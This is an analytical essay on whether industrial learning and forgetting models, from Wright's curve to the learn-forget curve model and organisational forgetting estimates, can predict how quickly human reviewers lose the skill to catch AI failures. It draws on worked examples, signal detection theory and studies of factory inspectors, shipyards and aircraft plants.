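# Do learning and forgetting models predict how fast human reviewers lose the skill to catch AI failures?

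## What the models describe and what a reviewer does

Learning curves are formulas for how a worker or a factory speeds up with repetition. Industrial engineers use them to estimate how long the next aircraft or radio will take to build. Forgetting curves, a later addition, estimate how much of that speed is lost when the work stops. People who check the output of AI systems seem to face a similar problem. Most of what they check is sound, so they rarely practise catching failures, and their ability to do so may fade. If the engineers' formulas also applied to reviewers, an employer could work out how often to retrain them, much as a factory works out the cost of a halt in production.

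A hypothetical reviewer at an insurance company reads forty letters a day that an AI system has drafted to claimants, and she must stop any that get the policy wrong. When she starts, she catches nine bad letters in ten. The system then improves until about one letter in 2,000 is wrong, so she sees a bad one roughly once every fifty working days. During one four-month stretch there are no bad letters, and she correctly approves everything. The next bad letter refuses a claim that the policy covers, and she approves that too. Had she lost the skill by then, and could her employer have used a formula to predict when she would?

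In *Ironies of Automation*, Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating a process takes away the practice its human backup needs. Bainbridge was writing mainly about chemical and power plants, where an operator watches the controls and takes over when something goes wrong. Manual skills deteriorate without use, so a formerly expert operator who has spent years monitoring may now be an inexperienced one. Knowledge also becomes harder to retrieve when it is rarely used. Yet operators tend to take over when the plant is already misbehaving, which calls for more skill than usual. Bainbridge also suspected that the first monitors of automated plants were relying on skills from their years of manual control, which their successors would never have, and concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most operator training. Bainbridge did not estimate how fast skills fade, so the argument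 can't be used to predict whether a skill will fade in three months or last ten years.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's irony to people who supervise AI agents, arguing that extended use of these systems wears down the abilities that supervision requires. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them, and asks when the lawyer stops noticing a strategic omission. Crosman reported in *Another potential AI problem* (2026) that bank leaders have a related concern about attention rather than skill, which is that staff will stop noticing errors because the AI is right most of the time.

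### Wright's curve, and what a break does to it

In 1936 the engineer T. P. Wright published evidence that the cost of building an airframe fell as the total number built went up. The rule that came out of this work, Wright's curve, is usually written as

T(x) = T1 × x^(−b)

where T1 is the time the first unit takes, x is the running count of units, and b sets how steep the improvement is. Engineers name a curve by what remains after each doubling. On an 80% curve, every doubling of output cuts the time per unit to 80% of what it was, which makes b equal to −ln(0.80)/ln(2), or 0.322. If the first unit takes 100 minutes, the second takes 80, the fourth 64 and the eighth 51. Gains come quickly at first and then very slowly: the thousandth unit takes about 11 minutes, and another thousand units of practice save only about two minutes more.

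*Cumulative Average Formulation*, part of the US Government Accountability Office's guide to cost estimating, explains that Wright's own version concerns the average cost of all units so far. If the first unit takes 100 minutes, an 80% curve then means that the first two average 80 minutes, so the second takes 60. Anyone comparing published learning rates has to check which version each one uses.

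Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, points out that Wright avoided calling his curve a learning curve and offered three possible explanations for it. The formula fits a record of output, but it does not show whether workers' skill or something else produced that record.

A forgetting curve accounts for breaks in production. GAO's *Production Rate Effects and Breaks in Production* separates the question of how much learning is lost from the question of how that loss affects the cost of later units. The usual answer to the second question is that work restarts at an earlier point on the same learning curve. Suppose a worker on the 80% curve has finished eight units. The ninth would take 49 minutes. If a break wipes out half of that experience, the worker restarts as though only four units had been finished, and the next one takes 60 minutes. Unit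 times then fall along the same curve as before. The forgetting curve has to supply the share of experience that survives a break of a given length. The learn-forget curve model (LFCM), which Jaber and Bonney published in 1996, is one way to compute that share.

However, "learning" here includes more than what individual workers remember. In GAO's illustration, a factory loses about 31% of its learning after a six-month halt. GAO attributes half of that loss to personnel, meaning workers whom the factory laid off or moved elsewhere, so that half can occur even if nobody forgets anything. A formula that fits a factory's losses may therefore be of little use for predicting how one person forgets.

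### What counts as practice for a reviewer

Applying any of this to the insurance reviewer runs into two difficulties before there is any data to look at.

Wright's curve describes time per unit, but a reviewer's speed doesn't show how well she catches failures. She could go from six minutes a letter to two because she has become an expert or because she has stopped reading the second page. Her times would look like a textbook learning curve in both cases.

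The other is deciding what a unit is. If every letter counts as practice, she has never had a break, and after a working year of 240 days she has read 9,600 letters and should be better than ever. If only the bad letters count, she has met about five in the year, with a gap of about ten weeks before each, so she is near the start of the curve and nearly always on a break. The same formula gives opposite predictions for the same reviewer. The truth is probably in between, since reading sound letters keeps her familiar with the policies even if it gives her no practice at noticing when one is wrong. Where it falls depends on transfer, the extent to which practice on one kind of task helps with another, and Wright's curve has no term for that.

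### Measuring whether she can still tell

Psychologists have a standard way to measure this sort of ability, called signal detection theory. The idea is that each letter gives the reviewer some amount of evidence that something is off. Bad letters give more of it on average, but the two groups overlap: some sound letters look odd and some bad ones look fine. She sets a threshold, the amount of evidence she needs before she flags a letter. Her catch rate is the share of bad letters that land above the threshold, and her false-alarm rate is the share of sound letters that do. Her sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the averages of the two groups, in standard deviations:

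d' = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(5%) is −1.64.

Suppose the reviewer starts out catching 90% of bad letters and wrongly flagging 5% of sound ones. Her d' is 1.28 + 1.64, or about 2.9. A year later she catches only 60% of bad letters. Whether she has lost skill depends on how her false-alarm rate has changed. If she still flags 5% of sound letters, her d' has dropped to about 1.9, which means she has become worse at telling bad letters from sound ones. If she now flags only about 0.4% of sound letters, her d' is still 2.9. She can tell the two apart as well as before, but she needs much stronger evidence before she flags a letter.

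| | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | d' | Threshold (standard deviations above the average sound letter) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 90% | 5% | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| Skill lost | 60% | 5% | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Threshold raised | 60% | 0.4% | 2.9 | 2.7 |

The remedies differ too. Retraining might help in the middle row but would be mostly wasted in the bottom one. Quality-control inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, note that the reason is usually a change in bias (the threshold moves), which has led to remedies that would fail if sensitivity were the problem. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose separating sensitivity from bias in the same way for people who look for errors in AI output.

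Overall accuracy is no substitute for sensitivity (d'), because two people with the same d' can differ in accuracy. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, describes two people taking a memory test in which half the faces are ones they have seen before. One recognises 84% of the old faces and mistakes 16% of the new ones for old, while the other scores 98% and 50%. The first is right 84% of the time and the second 74%, yet both have a d' of 2.0. Wixted also warns against testing people on items of only one kind, a mistake that is still common in research. If every item in a test for reviewers of AI output contains a planted error, the test cannot separate skill from readiness to flag.

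The formula for d' assumes that the evidence from sound and bad items follows normal curves of equal width, and Stanislaw and Todorov consider the assumption of equal width particularly doubtful. If it is wrong, d' changes when the reviewer's threshold changes, even though the reviewer's ability has not. This matters most at extreme rates such as 0.4%, which lie far in the tail of the curve.

The larger obstacle is measuring the reviewer's catch rate, because failures are rare. Her false-alarm rate is easier to measure because most letters are sound. Among 1,000 sound letters, a 5% false-alarm rate means 50 wrong flags and a 0.4% rate means 4, so a change that big should show up within weeks. But if one letter in 2,000 is bad, she would have to read 40,000 letters, about four years' work, to see twenty bad ones, and the ones she misses may never be discovered. An employer who wants to know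 her catch rate sooner has to plant known errors in her work (seeded errors).

### Four causes of a miss

When the reviewer approves the bad letter, at least four things could have gone wrong:

- Lost skill: she could once have spotted the mistake, and for lack of use she no longer can.
- Reduced inspection effort: she could still spot it, but she skimmed the letter or did not open it.
- A raised threshold: she noticed something odd and let it go. Rarity alone can push people this way, as studies of airport screening suggest.
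- An unfamiliar failure: the system made a kind of mistake that she never learned to look for.

The learning and forgetting models cover only the loss of skills a person once had. They don't cover attention, thresholds, or mistakes a reviewer never learned to catch. Bainbridge had already observed that training plant operators to recognise known faults does not prepare them for unknown ones. AI reviewers may well face the same problem, because each new version of a system can fail in new ways.

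d' does not cleanly isolate lost skill either. Suppose the reviewer is as good as ever but reads only two letters in three and approves the rest unread. Her catch rate falls from 90% to 60%, and her false alarms fall from 5% to 3.3%. Her d' is then about 2.1, which is hard to distinguish from the 1.9 of the reviewer who has lost her skill. To tell the two apart, someone would have to test her with a mix of bad and sound letters, tell her it is a test, and give her time to read everything. If she returns to 90% and 5%, she had not lost the skill. The bad letters in the test would also have to be of kinds she used to catch, because otherwise a failure she had never learned to catch would look like one she had forgotten how to catch.

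Accuracy can drop sharply with no time for forgetting. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI's help while the researchers lowered its reliability in steps from 90% to zero. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%, and only 37.5% of them said that the AI had got worse, even when asked directly. This happened within a laboratory task, so months of disuse during the trial cannot explain it. Simple laziness doesn't obviously explain it either, because the group that had to form its own view before seeing the AI's answer did worse than the other group in the final block, at 52% against 65%. That block was unusual because its sounds and images were deliberately mismatched. Also, 38% of the participants were still in training, so some may never have fully had the skill. Even so,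 a forgetting curve fitted to these accuracy figures would describe something other than forgetting.

Records from real workplaces have the opposite weakness, because they cover months but often lack the two rates needed to identify the cause. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI-written code. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the earlier half of each person's record to 36.8% in the later half. Growing trust, heavier workload or reduced inspection could each explain the rise. The researchers lean towards reduced inspection, partly because reviewers also wrote fewer comments. But they had no separate measure of code quality, and if the code was improving, more approvals may have been the right response.

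A record of someone's skill over time is a fair test of the formulas only if it shows what the researchers measured, what preceded the loss, and what shape the loss took. The measure matters because speed, catch rate and sensitivity can move in different directions. Forgetting models tie loss to time away from the task, so they don't cover a reviewer who gets worse while working every day, unless only the failures count as practice. The shape matters because a steep early drop that levels off calls for a different retraining schedule from a slow, steady decline. With this information, one can compare the record with what Wright's curve or the LFCM would have predicted for the same person over the same months.

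## Car-radio inspectors and the learn-forget curve model

The learn-forget curve model (LFCM) estimates how much of a worker's experience remains after a break. Jaber and Bonney (1996), in *Production breaks and the learning curve*, built it for factories that make goods in batches, where the best batch size depends partly on how much workers forget between batches. Engineers had modelled this loss since the late 1960s, but rather crudely. Peltokorpi and Jaber (2022) recount in *Interference-adjusted power learning curve model with forgetting* that Adler and Nanda took the remaining experience as an input without explaining where it came from, and that Carlson and Rowe used a forgetting rate that stayed the same however much the worker had practised before the break. In the LFCM, the forgetting rate depends on how much work she did before the break and how quickly she learned it.

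### From a break to a number

On Wright's curve, the nth unit takes T1 × n^(−b). A worker who has done x units has therefore spent about this much time on them:

t(x) = T1 × x^(1−b) / (1−b)

She then stops for a time B. Jaber and Bonney assume that her time per unit climbs back up along a second power curve, roughly a mirror image of the first. Her position on it depends on y, the number of units she would have reached if she had worked through the break:

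y = [(1−b) × (t(x) + B) / T1]^(1/(1−b))

Two conditions fix this forgetting curve. At the moment she stops, it must give the same time per unit as the learning curve. And after a break of some length D she has forgotten everything, so a unit takes her T1 again, as it would a beginner. Together they determine the forgetting exponent f, which is the steepness of the climb:

f = b(1−b) × log x / log(1 + D/t(x))

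The last step is to find the point on the original learning curve that has the same time per unit as she has now climbed back to. That point is the experience she has kept, u:

u = x × (y/x)^(−f/b)

Work resumes as if she had done u units, so the first one back takes T1 × (u + 1)^(−b).

Substituting y and f into the formula for u gives a shorter version that is easier to reason with:

u = x^(1−s), where s = log(1 + B/t(x)) / log(1 + D/t(x))

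With no break, s is 0 and all the experience survives. When the break is as long as D, s is 1 and a single unit survives. (It should strictly be none, but the formula only gets to zero after an infinitely long break.)

Take a reviewer of AI-drafted contracts who is on an 80% curve (b = 0.322) and whose first review took an hour. She does 200 reviews in about 54 hours, then takes four weeks (160 working hours) off. Suppose D, the time away that would erase everything she has learned, is 2,000 hours, or about a working year. Then y is about 1,538, f is 0.317, and u, the number of reviews' worth of experience she keeps, is about 27. Her next review takes about 21 minutes, instead of 11 without the break, and she needs roughly 40 hours of reviewing to regain her earlier speed. If D is 10,000 hours, she keeps 49 reviews' worth of experience and her next review takes 17 minutes.

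| Time away | Reviews' worth left, D = 2,000 hours | Next review | Reviews' worth left, D = 10,000 hours | Next review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 11 min | 200 | 11 min |
| 40 hours (one week) | 89 | 14 min | 114 | 13 min |
| 160 hours (four weeks) | 27 | 21 min | 49 | 17 min |
| 480 hours (twelve weeks) | 7 | 31 min | 20 | 23 min |
| 1,000 hours (about six months) | 3 | 40 min | 10 | 28 min |

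The reviewer loses experience much faster than she loses speed. If she has done 200 reviews and D is 2,000 hours, she loses 87% of her experience in four weeks away, but her time per review doesn't quite double because most of the improvement on Wright's curve comes in the first few units. More practice beforehand helps only a little. With 2,000 reviews behind her, she would keep 18% of her experience over the same break instead of 13%.

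An employer can measure T1, b, x and B. D is harder to measure because nobody keeps a trained reviewer away from work until she has forgotten everything. The analyst either assumes a value for D or picks the one that best fits the times recorded after shorter breaks.

### Two ways to count a reviewer's practice

The contract reviewer stopped reviewing altogether, whereas most people who check AI output keep reviewing but see no failures. Suppose she had spent the 160 hours reading contracts that all turned out to be sound. If every contract counts as practice, she would have gone from 200 reviews to about 1,538, and the next would take her under six minutes instead of 21.

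The same calculation can be done counting only flawed contracts as experience. If she has seen five of them and then works 1,000 hours without seeing another, with T1 still one hour and D still 2,000 hours, the model predicts that she retains about 1.2 failures' worth of experience. That is roughly what she had after her first flawed contract, even though she has spent the past six months reviewing contracts all day.

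The insurance reviewer in the earlier example met a bad letter about once every fifty working days (400 hours). With the same settings, her experience just before each bad letter settles at about 1.2 and grows no further, however long she stays in the job. That seems too pessimistic, partly because the count starts from zero and ignores what she learned in training or from writing letters herself.

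As a compromise, each sound letter could count as a small fraction of the practice a bad one gives. The answer would then depend almost entirely on that fraction, which the LFCM does not help to set. She reads about 2,000 sound letters for every bad one, so if each sound letter gives her even a thousandth as much practice as a bad one, the sound letters together give her twice as much.

Counting only failures also leaves T without an obvious meaning, since she can't start dealing with a bad letter until she has noticed it.

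### The radio inspectors

One test of the LFCM used data from real inspectors. The industrial engineer David Nembhard collected their times at the final inspection station of a car-radio plant. According to UW–Madison's *Employee ‘work memory’ affects rotation scheduling*, the plant already tracked individual radios by bar code, so he could record the computer-controlled part of each inspection at little extra cost. The station's 71 permanent workers handled six radio models, each with 130 inspection steps.

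*An empirical comparison of forgetting models* (Nembhard and Osothsilp, 2001) used six months of these times to compare 14 models. The LFCM came last overall, with a mean error of 1.62, compared with 0.110 for the recency model, which performed best.

The recency model discounts old practice instead of modelling a break directly. It takes the average time at which a worker did her units, measured from when she started, and divides it by the time at which she did the latest one. The result, R, shrinks after a long gap, and it reduces the experience that Wright's curve gets to use:

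time for the latest unit = T1 × (x × R^a)^(−b)

The parameter *a* sets how heavily the gap counts. Suppose a reviewer does 200 reviews evenly over 50 hours. Their average time is hour 25, half of the 50 hours elapsed, so *R* is 0.5. She then takes 150 hours off and does her next review at hour 200. The average is now about hour 26 out of 200, so *R* falls to about 0.13. If *a* is 1, her 201 reviews count as about 26, compared with about 100 without the gap.

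The model would be of limited use for rare failures, because R depends only on relative spacing. Someone who has met five failures a day apart gets the same R, and so the same predicted skill, as someone who has met five a year apart. R would reflect a gap that was unusually long compared with earlier ones, but if failures arrive at a steady rate, it doesn't depend on how slow that rate is. The LFCM has an advantage here, because its D ties the loss to actual hours.

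Jaber and Sikström (2004), in *A Note on "An Empirical Comparison of Forgetting Models"*, disputed the ranking. They refitted the LFCM to the radio data and got a mean error of 0.102, slightly lower than the recency model's and about a sixteenth of the original figure. They thought the original error was higher because Nembhard and Osothsilp had probably let the learning slope change after every break, whereas the LFCM assumes a single slope throughout. That seems plausible. An error fifteen times a rival model's on the same data looks more like a fitting problem than a bad theory, so the LFCM's last place probably shows little about the model.

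This doesn't show that the LFCM is the better model, because Jaber and Sikström chose T1, b and D to minimise the error over the same six months that they then scored. That is an easier test than the one Nembhard and Osothsilp had used, which judged the models on predictive performance. Jaber and Sikström also shuffled the times and break lengths to create extra samples, and found the two models about equally accurate, but this again measured fit rather than prediction. In *Authors' reply to "A note on 'An empirical comparison of forgetting models'"* (2004), Nembhard and Osothsilp accepted that the exchange might not settle how well the LFCM works in practice. *Real Time Implementation of Learning-Forgetting Models for Cycle Time Predictions* (2020) did try to predict how long assembly tasks would take after a break. One of the two best models was a modified LFCM in which D can differ from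 one break to the next.

These errors all concern inspection time, not how many faulty radios the inspector missed. The figures are useful only for comparing models, because the mean error in Jaber and Sikström's fit equals their fitted time for the first unit, 0.102. If both were in the same unit of measurement, the fit would be worthless.

### A value of D that could be almost anything

The seven breaks in the radio data lasted between 3.7 and 11.6 days. Estimating D from such short breaks requires extrapolating far beyond them, and the results are not believable. Jaber and Sikström's best fit put D at about 500 million. When Peltokorpi and Jaber refitted the same data in 2022, they got about 13 million billion, which is about 26 million times larger. They minimised squared errors instead of absolute ones, but that change in method would not move a well-determined quantity so far.

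They also fitted the modified LFCM, with a separate D for each break. If the model captured a real feature of memory, the values of D should be broadly similar across breaks, or at least change in an orderly way with experience.

| Break | Length | Units inspected before it | Fitted D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 days | 540 | about 3,200 |
| 2 | 6.5 days | 2,640 | about 1 billion |
| 3 | 11.6 days | 2,680 | effectively infinite |
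| 4 | 3.8 days | 2,940 | about 30 million |
| 5 | 4.7 days | 3,860 | about 1.3 trillion |
| 6 | 3.7 days | 4,260 | about 8 million |
| 7 | 11.2 days | 4,440 | effectively infinite |

For the two longest breaks, the software returned about the largest number a spreadsheet can hold, which effectively means no forgetting. If break length drove the loss, these breaks should have caused the most forgetting. Two breaks of 3.7 days each gave values that differ by a factor of more than 2,000.

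One reason the results are inconsistent is that the inspectors' learning curve was so flat. The fitted slopes correspond to a curve of about 90%, on which losing half of all experience adds only about 10% to the time per unit. Ordinary variation between batches of radios could easily hide that increase. The third break also came only 40 units after the second, which left very little work between them for judging the effect of either.

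The slope may also be flat because the times reflect how quickly people handled radios and stepped through a computer-controlled routine, with little judgement involved. *An interference-adjusted power learning curve for tasks with cognitive and motor elements* (Peltokorpi and Jaber, 2022) describes earlier estimates that purely mental work follows a curve of about 70% and purely physical work one of about 90%. The radio inspections fall at the physical end of that range. Alternatively, the workers may have been experienced and done most of their learning before the recording began. In either case, the times are a poor guide to someone whose job is to read a letter and notice that it misstates a policy.

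The logarithms in the LFCM also allow an absurd value of D to produce plausible predictions. If D in the contract example is 500 million hours, or about 57,000 years, the reviewer still loses more than a third of her experience in four weeks, and her next review takes just under 13 minutes. D is supposed to be the time it takes to forget everything, but a fitted value that large can't mean that. It only makes the curve bend by the right amount over a few days. An employer who estimated D from short breaks and used it to predict the effect of six months away would be relying on the part of the curve that the data constrain least.

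The data may not show one person's forgetting. Jaber and Sikström point out that the published plot runs to 5,500 units and that Nembhard and Osothsilp defined a unit as 20 consecutive radios. That makes 110,000 radios, so Jaber and Sikström concluded that the plot combines all the workers. Peltokorpi and Jaber treat the same plot as the record of one person. To inspect 110,000 radios in six months, one person would have to finish a 130-step inspection roughly every half minute, which is hard to believe. So either the plot combines many people or it counts single radios. If it combines many people, a different mix of workers after a break would look just like forgetting.

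### Longer breaks, in the laboratory

Longer breaks are easier to arrange in an experiment. In *Forgetting and the Learning Curve*, Bailey (1989) paid 35 people to spend four to eight hours learning to assemble and take apart a mechanical apparatus. They came back up to 114 days later and repeated the work for about four hours, and 31 of them produced usable data. Bailey measured forgetting as how much longer their first four attempts after the break took than their learning curves predicted.

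Together, how much people had learned and how long they had been away explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. This is fairly good evidence for the LFCM's two main components, x and B. It is also evidence about individuals, which the radio data may not be.

The LFCM's forgetting exponent depends on the learning slope, but Bailey found no relation between how fast people learned and how fast they forgot. In *Experiential learning and forgetting for manual and cognitive tasks*, Nembhard and Uzumeri used factory data and found that faster learners also forgot faster, in both a manual and a procedural job. The two findings may be compatible, because a fast learner has usually improved more by the time the break starts and so has more to lose, and Bailey's analysis had already taken the amount learned into account.

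Bailey also cited earlier psychological research which found that people forget very little of "continuous control" tasks, such as riding a bicycle, but can forget a good deal of procedural tasks, such as operating a computer. Working through a checklist is clearly procedural. Noticing that a fluent paragraph has left out an exclusion clause is harder to classify, so it isn't obvious which rate of forgetting an employer should use. Asking reviewers how much they remember won't help much, since Bailey's subjects were poor judges of this.

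Bailey's 114 days is about the longest break in this literature. Peltokorpi and Jaber mention a data-entry experiment with breaks of up to 82 days, and *Managerial Implications of Extended Breaks on Predicting Performance Times for Industrial Tasks* covers 58 people whose breaks lasted 2 to 83 days. The insurance reviewer's four months without a bad letter would already match or exceed the longest of these breaks.

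Even with longer breaks, the LFCM can only fail a test when one value of D has to account for at least two breaks. Peltokorpi and Jaber fitted the model to data from 39 people in experiments by Bailey and by Bailey and McIntyre. For the 29 who had only one break, it matched a benchmark in which the analyst could set the surviving experience to any value. This match was almost guaranteed, because when D can be chosen freely for each person, some value will reproduce almost any loss from a single break. For the ten people who had two breaks, the LFCM did slightly worse than the benchmark on average, and the recency model did much worse.

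### Losing experience without stopping

Peltokorpi and Jaber's own model drops the assumption that people forget only during breaks. They were thinking of interference, which is what psychologists call it when new information disrupts the memory of old information. In their model each repetition leaves a memory trace that starts to fade at once, even while the person carries on working. Experience is the sum of what remains of all the traces. If each trace loses the same proportion between one repetition and the next, n repetitions are worth

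(1 − e^(−γn)) / (e^γ − 1)

where γ is the rate of fading per repetition. This total doesn't grow forever. It levels off at 1/(e^γ − 1).

In one person's data, the best fit for γ was 0.335. After 11 assemblies, the person's effective experience equaled about 2.5 assemblies, and 11 more would barely have raised it. The model can therefore reproduce a common pattern in real learning data, where people improve quickly and then stop improving.

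Of the models here, this one is closest to the reviewer's situation because it allows skill to decline without a break in the work. If the repetitions are failures and their traces fade with time, the reviewer's skill would settle at a ceiling that depends on how often failures arrive. If failures became half as frequent, γ would double from 0.335 to 0.67 and the ceiling would drop from about 2.5 failures' worth of experience to about 1.0. An employer could use such a model to estimate how many seeded errors a month would keep a reviewer at a given skill level.

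The fitted model doesn't use real time. To get γ in that example, Peltokorpi and Jaber multiplied a rate of decay per minute by a fitted time step of about 24,000 minutes, or nearly 17 days, although each assembly took only about ten minutes. In effect, the model counts a session of about two hours as six months, then adds the 70-day break. It therefore can't be used to work out what happens to a reviewer over 17 real days, though it may be a reasonable way to describe mental overload in a beginner.

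The model is also very flexible because it uses a new decay rate for each stretch of work. It fitted the radio data best of the four models that Peltokorpi and Jaber tried, but it had 11 adjustable parameters, while the LFCM had three. Its results were weaker on records from 14 workers who assembled car safety seats. Among the 12 who had more than two breaks, it did worse than the benchmark for nine, and the modified LFCM was better on average. However, these records were untidy, since for 12 of the 14 workers at least one stretch of work showed no learning or at least one break showed no forgetting.

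### Models of inspection that leave out the misses

Some of Jaber's other work deals with inspection directly. Khan, Jaber and Wahab (2010), in *Economic order quantity model for items with imperfect quality with learning in inspection*, consider a buyer who has to screen every delivery for defective items. The screeners get faster along a learning curve, and between deliveries they keep all, some or none of what they have learned. If they are too slow, the buyer runs out of stock. Khan, Jaber and colleagues (2011), in *A review of the extensions of a modified EOQ model*, report that the buyer does best when all the learning carries over. The results come from numerical examples, and they only partly apply to the reviewer's problem because the screeners get faster but no better at telling good items from bad.

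*An economic order quantity (EOQ) for items with imperfect quality and inspection errors* (Khan, Jaber and Bonney, 2011) models screeners who pass some defective items and reject some good ones, which corresponds to a catch rate below 100% and a false-alarm rate above zero. But the model treats the probability of each mistake as known and unaffected by practice. The other paper includes learning but no errors, so neither models how practice changes error rates.

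Lolli, Balugani and colleagues (2019), in *Quality cost-based allocation of training hours using learning-forgetting curves*, use these curves to decide how many hours of training quality inspectors should get. Employers of AI reviewers face nearly the same question. But the paper's method assumes that inspectors make no errors, so training saves time but does not help them catch more defects. Lolli and colleagues mention one exception to the general pattern, a 2015 model by Givi, Jaber and Neumann that uses learning and forgetting to estimate human error rates.

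The LFCM can easily be rewritten to predict misses instead of minutes. If a new reviewer misses half of all failures and her miss rate falls along the same 80% curve, she would miss about 9% after 200 units of practice and about 17% after the four-week break, with D at 2,000 hours. Those figures look reasonable, but the radio data can't confirm them. They assume that misses follow a power curve, that the curve has the same slope as the one for speed, and that there is an agreed unit of practice. To test them properly, researchers would need a factory's permission to plant faulty radios on the line before and after a shutdown, then count how many the inspectors caught and how many good radios they rejected.

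## Shipyards, an airliner and space launches: how organisations forget

If the radio records combined many workers, a change of staff after a break could have looked like forgetting. Economists who study whole factories accept this mixture from the outset. They treat experience as a stock that belongs to the organisation, which adds to it by producing and gradually loses it:

K(t) = λK(t−1) + q(t)

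Here K(t) is the experience the organisation can still use in month t, q(t) is its output that month, and λ (lambda) is the share of the previous month's experience that it retains. Knowledge depreciates at a monthly rate of 1 − λ. If λ is 1, K is the total number of units produced so far, and the model reduces to Wright's curve.

The losses compound, so small differences in λ have large effects. A shipyard that stops work for 12 months keeps λ^12 of its experience, which is 54% if λ is 0.95 and 3% if λ is 0.75. On an 80% learning curve, the next ship would take about 22% more labour if λ is 0.95 and about three times the labour if λ is 0.75.

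Like Peltokorpi and Jaber's model of fading memory traces, this model predicts forgetting even without a break in work. At a steady output of q a month, experience settles at q/(1 − λ). The insurance reviewer in the earlier example meets a bad letter about every fifty working days, or 0.4 a month. If only bad letters count as experience, hers settles at eight letters' worth with λ at 0.95, and at 1.6 with λ at 0.75. Under the LFCM, the figure was about 1.2.

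A constant λ also removes the same proportion of experience every month, while the LFCM removes the largest proportion at the start. Suppose both models predict that the contract reviewer keeps 13% of her experience after four weeks away. After twelve weeks, she keeps 3.5% under the LFCM and 0.2% under a constant λ. An employer could fit both models to the same short break and get very different predictions for a long one.

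### Estimating λ from production records

Nobody can observe K directly, so economists estimate λ by trying different values. For each one, they calculate K from the output record and check how well it accounts for the labour each unit took. They then choose the value that fits best.

This method relies on changes in output. Suppose a yard has launched ten ships a month for years and then drops to five. If λ is 1, its experience is still growing, so each ship should take slightly less labour than the one before. If λ is 0.75, its experience falls from 40 ships' worth towards 20, and on an 80% curve each ship ends up taking 25% more labour. So if hours per ship rise during the slowdown, the best-fitting λ will be well below 1. But a steel shortage could have caused both the slowdown and the extra hours, by leaving workers waiting for plates. Without data on steel, the economist will count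 those hours as forgetting.

The best-known estimates of how fast organisations forget come from Liberty ships, the standardised cargo ships that American yards built during the Second World War. Leonard Rapping concluded in 1965 that learning explained the yards' rising productivity. Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, accounted for the possibility that this learning depreciates and found that it did so very quickly. *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, an essay that draws on César Hidalgo's 2025 book *The Infinite Alphabet*, gives their estimate as 15% to 25% a month. At those rates, a yard that stopped building ships for a year would keep between 3% and 14% of its experience.

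A yard that loses 25% of its experience a month loses half of it in about ten weeks. Welders seem unlikely to have forgotten their trade that fast, especially while they were still building ships. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, reconstructed the data from primary sources at the National Archives and found much slower forgetting, possibly none. The new data allowed him to control for changes in what the yards were building. Without that control, the extra hours needed when a yard switches to a more complicated ship would be counted as lost experience.

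The essay gives Thompson's estimate as a loss of 3% to 6% of knowledge a month and adds that a yard would lose half its knowledge in about a year. That is right for 6%, but at 3% it would take nearly two years.

C. Lanier Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* (2000) uses labour hours for individual aircraft to study production of the Lockheed L-1011 TriStar, a wide-body airliner. Lockheed cut production sharply in the mid-1970s, and hours per aircraft then rose, which Wright's curve can't explain. Benkard's estimates imply that Lockheed retained about 61% of its experience after a year, a loss of about 4% a month. He also found that experience with the original L-1011 carried over only partly to a later variant. Some of what workers had learned was specific to the original model, so it became less useful when the product changed, even if they remembered it.

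Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski (2012), in *Organizational and Individual Learning and Forgetting*, argue that researchers have overstated this sort of forgetting. Nickelsburg and Pilarski had worked on the costs of the MD-80 airliner at its manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, so they had seen a slowdown from the inside. Clement (2011), in *Is forgetting a problem?*, says they first looked at strikes, when production workers were away but managers kept working on the line. Costs at both manufacturers rose slightly around each strike and soon returned to normal. This is weak evidence against Benkard, because the managers kept practising and a strike is much shorter than a slump in orders.

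Their cost model is more of a problem for him. It included strikes, parts shortages and the grounding of aircraft already in service, because airlines sometimes demanded parts from unfinished planes to repair the grounded ones. These factors tracked the MD-80's costs closely, including a period when costs rose as the company increased output. For the L-1011 they had no data on parts shortages and used a proxy, but forgetting again explained much less once these factors were included. Kleiner and colleagues claim only that the simpler explanations do at least as well as forgetting. If the two explanations fit equally well, we can't tell from the L-1011 record whether Lockheed forgot 4% a month.

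The last column of the table applies each estimate to the insurance reviewer, again counting only bad letters as practice.

| Record | Study | Loss per month | Left after a year's halt | Where the reviewer's experience settles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberty ships | Argote, Beckman and Epple | 15–25% | 3–14% | 1.6–2.7 bad letters' worth |
| Liberty ships, allowing for product mix | Thompson | 3–6%, possibly zero | 48–69%, possibly all | 6.7–13, or no limit |
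| Lockheed L-1011 | Benkard | about 4% | about 61% | about 10 |

The two Liberty ship estimates describe the same yards in the same war, yet one implies several times as much lasting experience for the reviewer as the other. If an employer took a value of λ from this literature, the result would depend mostly on which economist's estimate they used.

### Skill decay, staff turnover and obsolete knowledge

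Even with an accurate λ, an employer wouldn't know what to do about the loss. A yard loses experience when its welders get out of practice, when they leave, and when the design changes so that their knowledge no longer applies. An employer can't separate these causes using output records, because the records don't show who did the work.

David and Brachet (2011), in *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, used records of about 613,000 trauma runs in Mississippi between 1991 and 2005 to reconstruct how much experience each paramedic had. For the runs from 2001 onwards, they examined how that experience affected the time from the alert to the patient's arrival at hospital, which averaged 36 minutes. Dispatchers send the nearest available ambulance, not the best crew, so experienced paramedics are unlikely to have been given harder cases that made them look slower.

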